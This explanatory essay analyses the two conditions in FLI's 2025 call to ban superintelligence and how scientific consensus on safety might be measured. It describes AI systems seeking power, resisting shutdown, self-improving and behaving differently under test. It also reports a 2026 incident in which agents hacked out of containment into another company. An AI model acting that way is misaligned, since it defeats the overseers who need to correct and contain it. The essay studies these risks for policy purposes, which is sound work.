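# Scientific consensus and public support as conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence

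## The October 2025 statement and the wording of its two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, published a one-sentence call for a ban on building superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI, not yet built, that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would hold at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. By mid-2026 more than 70,000 people had signed, including AI researchers, Nobel laureates, clergy, retired officials, actors and prominent figures from both sides of American politics.

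The Future of Life Institute's thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that is "not lifted before there is" enough agreement among scientists and enough support from the public. It requires "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (the consensus condition) as well as "strong public buy-in" (the public condition).

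In a context paragraph above the sentence, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, then notes that many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It lists the worries this raises: people could lose their economic role, their freedoms, their dignity and their control over events; national security could suffer; humanity could even die out. FLI ends the paragraph by explaining that it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge requires people who share a view to know that others share it too. FLI therefore wrote the sentence for people to sign in public, and it lacks much of what a court or regulator would need to apply it.

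### Superintelligence, alignment and control

The proposed ban does not cover machines that outperform every human only at a single task, some of which already exist. Lord Tarassenko explained the distinction in a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), using a five-level scale from the AI company Google DeepMind. A level 1 system matches an unskilled person, and a level 5 system outperforms all humans. The scale also separates narrow AI, which is for one application, from general AI. AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, counts as superhuman narrow AI. Superintelligence in FLI's sense is general AI at level 5.

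FLI has defined superintelligence in more than one way. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), its press release, announces the October launch, although the institute's site now dates it March 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the signed statement requires AI to "significantly" outperform them at "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and biology, but not at politics or persuasion, might meet only the looser definition, so the choice between them would affect when a ban starts to apply. The stricter definition is the better one to use because it is in the text that people signed.

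Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. A misaligned system pursues something else. Training shapes a modern system's goals, rather than engineers writing them line by line, and Clement-Jones (2026) told the Lords in *Superintelligent AI* that the system's creators cannot interpret this process. Lord Strasburger described two ways misalignment could become dangerous. One is an intelligence explosion, in which a system improves its own algorithms and designs better successors faster than people can step in. The other is power-seeking. Resources, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, so a system may seek them without being asked.

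Control is the ability to oversee a system, correct it and switch it off, whatever its goals. Clement-Jones credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the standard formulation of the problem, which is how people keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argues that superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Clement-Jones and Browne both hold that no method exists today for controlling AI that is smarter than people, which is the factual premise behind the consensus condition. Lord Patel accepted the danger but thought that controlling such developments could not be beyond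 human ingenuity.

### The signatories

The signatories FLI gathered were unusually varied. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Russell. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers included conservatives such as Bannon to try to reach Trump's political movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

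None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the statement. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he personally offered it to all of them. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an FLI newsletter from the weeks after the launch, lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Tegmark also reports that someone at a top company would have signed but feared for his career. A commenter from OpenAI who disagreed with the statement replied that colleagues who wanted to sign should do so, and that he thought signing would not harm their careers.

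The number of people who have signed is less clear than it should be. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signatures on the day of release, and FLI claimed over 15,000 by the end of that day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The newsletter reported almost 65,000. A July 2026 copy of the statement's website gives 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

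Yet the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters shows 134,015 signatures for the same statement. In the January debate, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee referred to more than 100,000 members of civil society, which fits the larger number better. FLI says that it puts every published signature through email verification, spam and duplicate filters and a staff review, so one counter may include entries that the other leaves out, though this is a guess. The more cautious figure is 71,390, and by that count roughly nine tenths of the signatures came in during the first weeks.

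### Two earlier statements, from 2023

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), had made a more immediate demand, calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote to that phrase cites principles with a much milder standard, under which AI must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*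 (2025).

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anyone could check whether six months had passed, and people could use GPT-4 and measure its abilities. The 2025 statement sets no time limit, and its ban covers a technology that does not exist. The ban would end only if there were a change in what scientists expect and what the public wants. An early form of the public condition appears in the 2023 letter, whose signatories wrote that decisions about developing such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

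In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. Signing did not commit them to any policy, because the statement proposes none. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the 2023 statement as an effort to establish a consensus about risk, the pause letter as a specific policy on a clear time frame, and the 2025 statement as a broad coalition's view of the risks that also calls for action.

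Mowshowitz, who signed the May 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 statement but refused to sign the pause letter, places the 2025 statement between the other two. He says it goes further than naming a priority but would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI. He adds that its loudest opponents mostly do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, and that if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. Tegmark thinks the 2025 wording separates people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who do not want a race at all. In his view, both groups could sign the extinction statement, but only the second can sign the 2025 one.

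### What the sentence requires

Tegmark acknowledges that the terms are loose. Many people asked him why FLI did not define them as carefully as a law would, and he answered that detailed wording should come later, once there is political will for a ban. He argues that laws against child pornography developed this way, with legislators settling who counts as a child after there was broad agreement that some ban was needed. Some signatories also had reservations about the drafting. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, would have written a different statement. Soares supported this one to avoid what he called the narcissism of small differences, and Mowshowitz felt the same.

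So signing the statement doesn't mean agreeing with every word. A close reading is still worthwhile, because anyone who turns the sentence into a rule has to choose one meaning for each word.

Start with "not lifted before". Write L for "the ban has been lifted", C for "the consensus condition held at the time" and P for "the public condition held at the time". The sentence then amounts to

L ⇒ (C ∧ P),

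that is, if the ban has gone, both conditions must have held when it went. The reverse, (C ∧ P) ⇒ L, is nowhere in the text. Each condition is necessary and neither is sufficient. Even the two together are not sufficient: with scientists agreed and the public in favour, a government could keep the ban for some further reason and still be acting consistently with the statement.

That gap lets people with different aims sign the same statement. Bengio's comment in the press release is about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect, or at least allow for, an end to the ban. In the same release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral. Neither would have an obvious reason to lift the ban if scientists declared the technology safe. Commenters under *Which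 side of the AI safety community are you in?* noticed the same division, between "never build it" and "don't build it until it can be done safely", and several thought that the two camps want the same thing in practice for now. That seems right, since they would disagree about lifting the ban only once the conditions looked close to being met.

Because "and" joins the two conditions, either scientists or the public can keep the ban in place, even if the other group wants it lifted. Giving the public this veto has lost FLI some support. One commenter would happily have signed the first clause alone but would not endorse settling a critical decision by polls or a vote, citing Brexit as a warning. Another replied that the text does not imply direct democracy, only some way for humanity at large to have a say.

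The wording also places the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban. If scientists are split, or have not studied the matter enough to have a view, there is no consensus that development will be safe, and the ban stays even if nobody has shown that superintelligence would be dangerous. Browne's account of the first nuclear test, in 1945, illustrates the kind of agreement that would count. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculation, found this extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. He writes that leading AI scientists have reached no such reassuring result about superintelligence and are telling governments the opposite.

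The most demanding word is probably "will". If the text read "can be done safely", researchers could satisfy it by producing a tested, well-understood method that a careful team could follow. "Will be done safely" is a forecast of what developers will actually do. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the Lords debate, described companies that each feel compelled to move faster because their competitors do. If a sound method existed but added a year to the work, a researcher who believes him could agree that superintelligence can be built safely but not that it will be, because they would expect some developer to skip the slow steps.

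The sentence also doesn't specify whose development the forecast covers. It could be a single licensed project or everyone allowed to build once the ban ends. Lord Markham argued in the same debate that superintelligent AI would be far easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting there first than about the West. He was objecting to a one-sided moratorium, but his point also makes the forecast harder, since a scientist who trusts the leading laboratory may not trust those behind it. Making the forecast therefore requires knowledge of regulators, rival states and commercial incentives as well as machine learning.

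No forecast of this sort is certain, so scientists would also have to agree on how much risk the word "safely" allows. Strasburger told the Lords that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Mowshowitz wants the danger of everyone dying to be very low, "not zero, but far lower than it is now". Two researchers with the same estimate of the risk could therefore disagree about whether the condition is met.

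"Safely" and "controllably" are separate requirements, and a system could meet one without the other. Strasburger's first example of harm was a small group using a superintelligence it controls to concentrate economic and political power, leaving most people powerless. That system would be controllable but unsafe for most people. The opposite case would be a benevolent, harmless system that nobody could overrule or switch off. Neither system would satisfy FLI's wording. Bengio sets a stricter standard for safety than many engineers would. He wants AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use.

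It may also be impossible for anything to be both superintelligent and controllable. Fry considers this impossible by definition, while Tegmark says only that it remains controversial whether anyone could devise superintelligence that meets agreed safety standards. If Fry is right, the consensus condition can never honestly be met and the conditional ban is permanent, though the thirty-word statement does not describe it that way.

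The adjectives in the two conditions are also imprecise. "Broad" has no numerical threshold. If four researchers in five expected a safe outcome and the fifth expected extinction, one reader could call that broad consensus and another an alarming split. "Strong" could refer to the size of a majority or to how firmly people hold their view. "Public" does not specify a country. The poll FLI released with the statement covered only Americans, but the signatories come from many countries and the risk they describe falls on everyone.

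The text also does not name an institution that would declare a condition met. Tegmark likes to compare his proposed standards to those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which in effect bans each new medicine until independent experts have approved it after clinical trials. But a drug company knows where to send its evidence and who will rule on it, whereas FLI's sentence requires only that "there is" a consensus and does not specify who would judge the evidence. It also makes no provision for a consensus that falls apart on new evidence after the ban has ended. Legislators have begun to face such questions. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK on 8 September 2026.

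The words "prohibition" and "development" are also open to interpretation. The commenter from OpenAI objected that people have no agreed definition of superintelligence, let alone of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general. Another commenter answered that a prohibition need not be a law. In 1975, biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research without a law, through strong consensus and moral pressure.

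### How paraphrases change the demand

Few people repeat the sentence exactly, and most of the changes make the conditions easier to meet. The most common change is from "will" to "can". Browne writes that the call he signed would prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it "can be developed safely". His version loses the forecast about real developers that "will" expressed, and it also omits "broad" and "controllably". The Daily Beast also changes "will" to "can", and it puts "can be developed safely and controllably" in quotation marks as if the signatories had written it.

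Clement-Jones gave the Lords a third version, in which the ban would last until scientists broadly agree on "how it can be done safely and with strong public buy-in". Scientists would have to agree on a method, which is more than a general belief that safety is achievable, but they would not have to predict that anyone will use it. Taken literally, the wording also makes public buy-in part of what scientists must agree on, so the public no longer has a separate veto. It would be unfair to make much of this, since he was speaking under a four-minute limit. He also attributed the demand to a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which suggested several possible prohibitions without fixing a list.

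Foster's shorter version in the same debate was a prohibition "until there is scientific and public consensus". It omits safety and control, so it does not specify what scientists must agree on. It also makes the public condition stricter, since "consensus" suggests something near unanimity, which "strong buy-in" does not.

Browne's "widespread public consent" also differs in meaning from "strong public buy-in". "Widespread" describes how many people agree, while "strong" describes, at least partly, how firmly they agree. Consent is permission, which the people who would bear a risk can give or withhold. Buy-in is a business term for the support that a project's promoters try to win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, or people would be angry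 and not let it be built. A successful sales campaign might well produce strong buy-in, but many people would hesitate to call the result consent.

Other paraphrases make the condition stricter. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, objected to what he called its "until proven safe" clause, and the Center for AI Safety used nearly the same words when it summarised FLI's poll. Consensus does not require proof, since experts agree that many technologies are acceptably safe without anyone having proved it. A proof that only a handful of people could follow might also produce no consensus for years. Mowshowitz does not believe that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe; he says that people reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most things. On his view, requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban, while requiring consensus, as FLI's statement does, would not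 necessarily do so.

FLI's own publicity departs from the text as well. Its press release describes a prohibition until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". This version omits the scientists, which leaves unclear who would judge whether the technology is safe. The campaign's page of ready-made social media posts, SoSha's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, introduces the demand accurately, but it offers supporters a post that calls for a ban "until it can be made safe and controllable" and mentions neither scientists nor the public. Russell departed further from the text in his comment as a signatory, writing that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures. On the same page, Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence.

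Descriptions of the ban also differ on what it would stop. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". In FLI's sentence, development must be safe, which includes training and testing well before release. This difference matters in practice because a system can do damage before its developer releases it. Miotti recalls that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of containment and into another company. Semafor's writer described a ban that starts even earlier, on "research that could lead to" superintelligence. On a wide reading, that would cover much of present-day AI research, including work on alignment.

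Nearly all these versions also use the word "until". In ordinary English, a ban "until" something happens ends when it happens, so the paraphrase turns minimum requirements for lifting the ban into conditions that end it. Harari or Moore could sign the original and object to the paraphrase. In March 2026 a coalition that includes FLI issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer set of demands. The News' *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) summarises it as saying that the race to superintelligence should halt "unless" there is broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. This summary keeps both adjectives but omits what the scientists are supposed to agree on.

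## How scientific agreement on safety could be measured

FLI's sentence gives no method for finding out whether a scientific consensus exists. Scientists and regulators have used five methods on other questions: counting published papers, surveying researchers, collecting probability estimates from selected experts, appointing panels to assess the evidence, and letting outsiders look for flaws in a written argument for safety.

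### Counting papers

The best-known measurements of scientific consensus come from climate science. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, describes nine of them, starting with a 2004 study by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes. She read 928 abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that disputed human-caused warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues sorted almost 12,000 abstracts by whether they agreed that humans are causing global warming, rejected the idea or took no position. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97% agreed that humans are the cause.

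This method takes a set of papers that match a search term and produces a percentage, which depends heavily on how the researchers treat papers that take no position. About two thirds of Cook's abstracts took no position, so only about a third of the total endorsed human-caused warming. Cook's team excluded the abstracts without a position, reasoning that scientists don't keep restating what they all accept. The same reasoning would fail for AI. A paper on faster training takes no position on superintelligence because it is about something else, and people who write about superintelligence have often chosen the subject because they fear it or want to build it.

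*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes two further limits of literature reviews. The literature may not contain the exact statement a government is interested in, and a review mixes opinions from several years when the government wants to know what scientists think now. Both limits would affect the consensus condition. Technical papers discuss whether a safety method works, but seldom whether every developer will use it. If a breakthrough in alignment led a government to consider lifting the ban, nearly all the papers it could count would predate the breakthrough.

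### Surveying researchers

A survey can ask scientists whether they agree with an exact statement and get results within weeks. Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, has proposed an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus that would poll as many as 100,000 scientists at a time, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Institute for scientific facts’ aims to smash fake news*. In a trial his team ran in June 2023, colleagues at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed a one-question survey to 20,085 scientists, nearly always at their own institution. It gave them a statement that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, and asked them to rate it on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Within a month 6,807 had answered, and 93.2% of them agreed.

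In his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers argued that people can treat a claim as lasting fact once about 95% of a large and diverse scientific community accepts it. In his own survey, agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of that threshold. His team suggests why scientists who accept the viral cause might not have clicked "agree". Some hold that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that a virus triggers COVID-19 but lifestyle and other illnesses also help cause it. Others may enjoy being contrary, or may have picked "strongly disagree" because it came first in the list. Answers about superintelligence would contain the same noise, so a 95% threshold could keep the ban in place even if almost every researcher were privately convinced that superintelligence could be built safely.

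Bad wording can ruin a survey. Coda Story describes an earlier pilot in which Vickers asked colleagues about the colour of grass, expecting them all to agree. They argued over whether colour belongs to the grass or to the light, and the data were nearly worthless. Surveys about AI have the same problem. The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI venues. In its December 2024 round, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The group does not know why the gap is so large.

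Nonresponse also makes scientific agreement hard to measure. Vickers's survey had a response rate of 33.9%, which is high for this kind of work; his team compares it with 25% for the leading climate survey. Of those who replied, 93.2% agreed with the statement. Agreement among all the scientists contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 32% (0.339 × 0.932), if every nonrespondent disagreed, to about 98%, if every nonrespondent agreed. The true figure is surely near the top of that range, but we infer that from what is already known about COVID-19, not from the survey. No such background knowledge would help with superintelligence. Nonrespondents may also be more likely to disagree, since agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the trial and fell after a reminder email brought in slower respondents.

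Vickers's team also left out scientists who work in industry, mainly because their email addresses are harder to find. This does little harm to a survey about a virus, but a survey about superintelligence that did the same would exclude many of the people who build the most advanced systems.

### The share of experts and the level of risk

The COVID-19 statement is either true or false, so one number, the share who agree, is enough to describe the result. Safety comes in degrees, and a test for it needs two numbers. Let pᵢ be the probability that expert i gives to a catastrophe if the ban ends. Let r be the highest risk that counts as safe, and s the share of experts who must think the risk is no higher than that. With n experts in all, the test is

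(number of experts with pᵢ ≤ r) / n ≥ s.

Experts can agree about the risk of superintelligence without agreeing that developing it is safe. Suppose that 95% of experts each put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If r, the highest chance that counts as safe, is 1%, then at most one expert in twenty thinks development will be safe, and the test fails badly. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of it amounts to an expected 400 million deaths. A headline saying that 95% of experts agree about the risk would be accurate, but their shared estimate would be a reason to keep the ban.

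Someone has to set r, the acceptable level of risk, before anyone counts the experts. Scientists can estimate the risk, pᵢ, but how much risk to accept is a question about values, on which machine learning researchers have no special authority. If the organisers ask researchers whether superintelligence will be "safe" without specifying r, each respondent will apply their own threshold, and the survey may show disagreement about the level of risk even when their estimates agree.

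The order also matters because officials who choose r after seeing the estimates can nearly always find a value that produces the result they want.

Control is a separate requirement in FLI's wording, so it needs its own question and its own pair of numbers.

### Expert elicitation and shared errors

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. The organisers choose the experts, define each outcome precisely, give everyone the same background material and ask for numerical estimates. Engineers and regulators use it when they must make a decision before the data are available, for instance about the safety of old dams or nuclear waste stores.

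MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 categories of AI risk, read one another's reasoning and revised their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When asked to assume cost-effective countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. IDM adds that many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

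These figures sound far worse than the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century from an earlier forecasting tournament, which IDM also mentions, but they include outcomes much less severe than extinction. In the MIT study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cause 100 billion dollars of losses. The second number in the test is meaningless until everyone knows which outcome the probability refers to.

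A more basic weakness is that nobody can check these experts' record. Some organisers of expert elicitations first ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI experts necessarily lack a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. AI experts also disagree widely on narrower questions. When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%.

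Averaging many opinions helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose that each expert's estimate equals the truth plus an error, that all the errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have the same correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

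n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8 and n_eff is 4.98, so the thousand experts are equivalent to about five independent ones. Inviting more hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in this example. Ten experts already give an n_eff of 3.6. For 1,000 experts, n_eff would be about 20 at a correlation of 0.05 and about 2 at 0.5.

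Statisticians make the same correction when they survey people in clusters, such as pupils in the same classroom. Treating every pair of experts as equally correlated is a simplification, because real experts fall into groups. If a thousand experts were split evenly among ten schools of thought, and their errors correlated at 0.5 within a school and not at all between schools, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent experts. Doubling the size of each school would barely change that number, while adding ten new schools of the original size would double it. A certifying body would therefore learn more from a few dozen people with different training and employers than from another thousand who attend the same conferences.

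The formula also covers only errors that differ from one expert to another. If every expert is too optimistic by the same amount, averaging their estimates does not reduce that error, however independent the experts are in other respects.

Worse, experts appear to agree more closely when they share more of their errors, because under the same assumptions the expected variance of their estimates around their own average is σ²(1 − ρ). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes an extreme case. Kauk put an AI Impacts question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much. Judged by agreement alone, the models would be much closer to a consensus than the researchers.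 Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the training data, including published expert polls. The models mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or other experts in 18% of their explanations.

Human experts don't copy one another so directly, but they read the same papers, and many have had the same teachers and employers. A Delphi exercise may add to the problem, because participants see one another's reasoning before they revise their answers. That can correct individual mistakes, but it can also spread a persuasive wrong argument through the whole panel. No one can measure ρ for superintelligence, since measuring errors requires knowing the truth. The nearest substitute would be to measure how far the same experts err together on questions that have already been settled, such as how fast AI would pass particular tests.

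### Assessment panels

Governments often appoint a panel to assess scientific agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known example, and physicists have used smaller panels to review the safety of particle colliders. Panel members read the published research, argue about it, answer comments from outside reviewers and agree on a text.

A test of safety needs two separate judgments, and the IPCC already reports both. It states its confidence in a finding, which depends on how much evidence there is and how far it agrees, and separately states how likely an outcome is, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%. A panel on superintelligence could likewise report high confidence that the risk of catastrophe is below one in ten thousand, or high confidence that it is 5%. Unlike a survey, the panel could also explain its reasons, and critics could check them.

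Panels have their own weaknesses. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a state with an interest in the result can press for softer language. Each round of IPCC reports takes several years, a long time in AI. Because the members of a panel sign one text, readers may not learn that some of them nearly refused. The shared-error formula also applies to panels, and whoever appoints the members influences ρ.

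AI already has a panel of this kind. Bengio, who signed FLI's statement, chairs a group of experts that publishes a regular review of the evidence on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records disagreement about whether AI will greatly speed up AI research. It cites a pilot study that asked for the probability that AI would soon lead to as much progress in two years as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is mixed.

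This panel was not asked to certify anything, but its finding is still useful. A runaway acceleration of AI research is one of the main ways people might lose control of AI, so experts who can't agree on how likely it is would struggle to agree that development will be controllable. FLI's wording puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift the ban, so honest disagreement among the panel effectively means that the condition is not met.

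### Safety cases and open attack

Surveys, elicitations and panels all produce opinions. In industries where accidents can kill people, regulators commonly ask the operator for something more definite, a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator starts with a main claim, such as "this reactor can lose all outside power without releasing radiation", then breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with tests, calculations or operating records, so that a reviewer can find the exact step that fails.

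Because FLI's ban covers development, a safety case that a company wrote just before release would come too late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy it, and it counts design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards as development. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

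The simplest argument that a weak AI model is safe is that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A developer of superintelligence couldn't use that argument, since the system would by definition outperform people at nearly everything. The developer would have to argue that the system's goals are safe or that people could control it, and the science of both is immature.

A company that writes its own safety case has reasons to overlook flaws in it. Cryptographers deal with this problem through public competitions. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants a new encryption standard, it invites teams to submit complete designs, with working code and their reasons for thinking the designs are secure. Anyone in the world may try to break the designs, and NIST eliminates the losers in several rounds over a period of years.

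One such competition, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, included a candidate called SIKE, which two computers could use to agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to. SIKE relied on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Castryck and Decru (2023) list the earlier attacks in their conference slides. On an ordinary computer, the time needed for the best general attack grew with the fourth root of p, a very large prime number. In SIKEp434, the version aimed at the lowest of NIST's security levels, p has 434 binary digits, so the attack would have taken about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which no computer could finish.

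On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the competition's fourth round. On 30 July, two researchers at KU Leuven posted a new attack, and a member of NIST's public forum shared it there the same day (Doge Protocol, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, 2022). The first version of the attack broke SIKEp434 in about an hour on a single processor core. The current version of the paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), gives the time as about ten minutes. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) lists about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three more secure versions of SIKE. Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, conceded that the attack broke it (The Hacker News, 2022).

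The attack on SIKE settled the question of its security without a survey of cryptographers, because it came with code that anyone could run to recover the secret key. A survey earlier that July would have measured the confidence of people who all knew the same attacks. The new attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIDH existed, but that cryptographers had not thought to apply. This is the kind of shared error that n_eff is used to describe, and adding more cryptographers with the same background might not have exposed it.

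The break also shows that an absence of successful attacks proves little, since SIDH had survived for eleven years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety case contains a fatal flaw, and that each of five independent teams would find such a flaw 30% of the time. If all five find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 14%. If the teams think so alike that they would all find or miss the same flaws, it is still about 41%. A certifying body could estimate how good its reviewers are by planting flaws in practice cases and counting how many they find, though reviewers may be better at finding the kinds of flaws that people know how to plant than other kinds.

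Superintelligence would be harder to test by attack than a cipher. "Controllable" lacks the exact definition of failure that a cipher has. A capable AI system, unlike a cipher, might also change its behaviour when it is under test. Outside attackers would need access to the model and its training records, which companies guard as trade secrets and which could be dangerous if they leaked. Most importantly, some flaws in a safety case for superintelligence might come to light only after a system had escaped control, whereas NIST could drop SIKE with little disruption because it had not yet become a standard.

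Open attack is still the best of the five methods for the consensus condition, provided it comes before any count of opinions. Reviewers would attack the safety case for a fixed period. They would be paid for valid objections and given access to smaller models of the same design. A single objection that the developer couldn't answer would keep the ban in place, however many experts favoured lifting it. If the developer answered every objection, experts could then estimate the remaining risk through a survey or elicitation, and they would have something specific to judge.

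### What AI researchers think now

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the previous round had 2,778 respondents. The group thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it, and that her team's brief description of the 2022 round may be partly to blame.

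The survey's best-known question asks respondents how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reads the lower quartile from a chart of the same survey as 1% and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

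With these figures it is possible to run the two-number test roughly, trying several values for the highest acceptable risk.

| Highest acceptable risk | Respondents whose estimate is within it |
|---|---|
| 1% | at least 25% |
| just under 10% | 49% |
| just under 25% | 74% |

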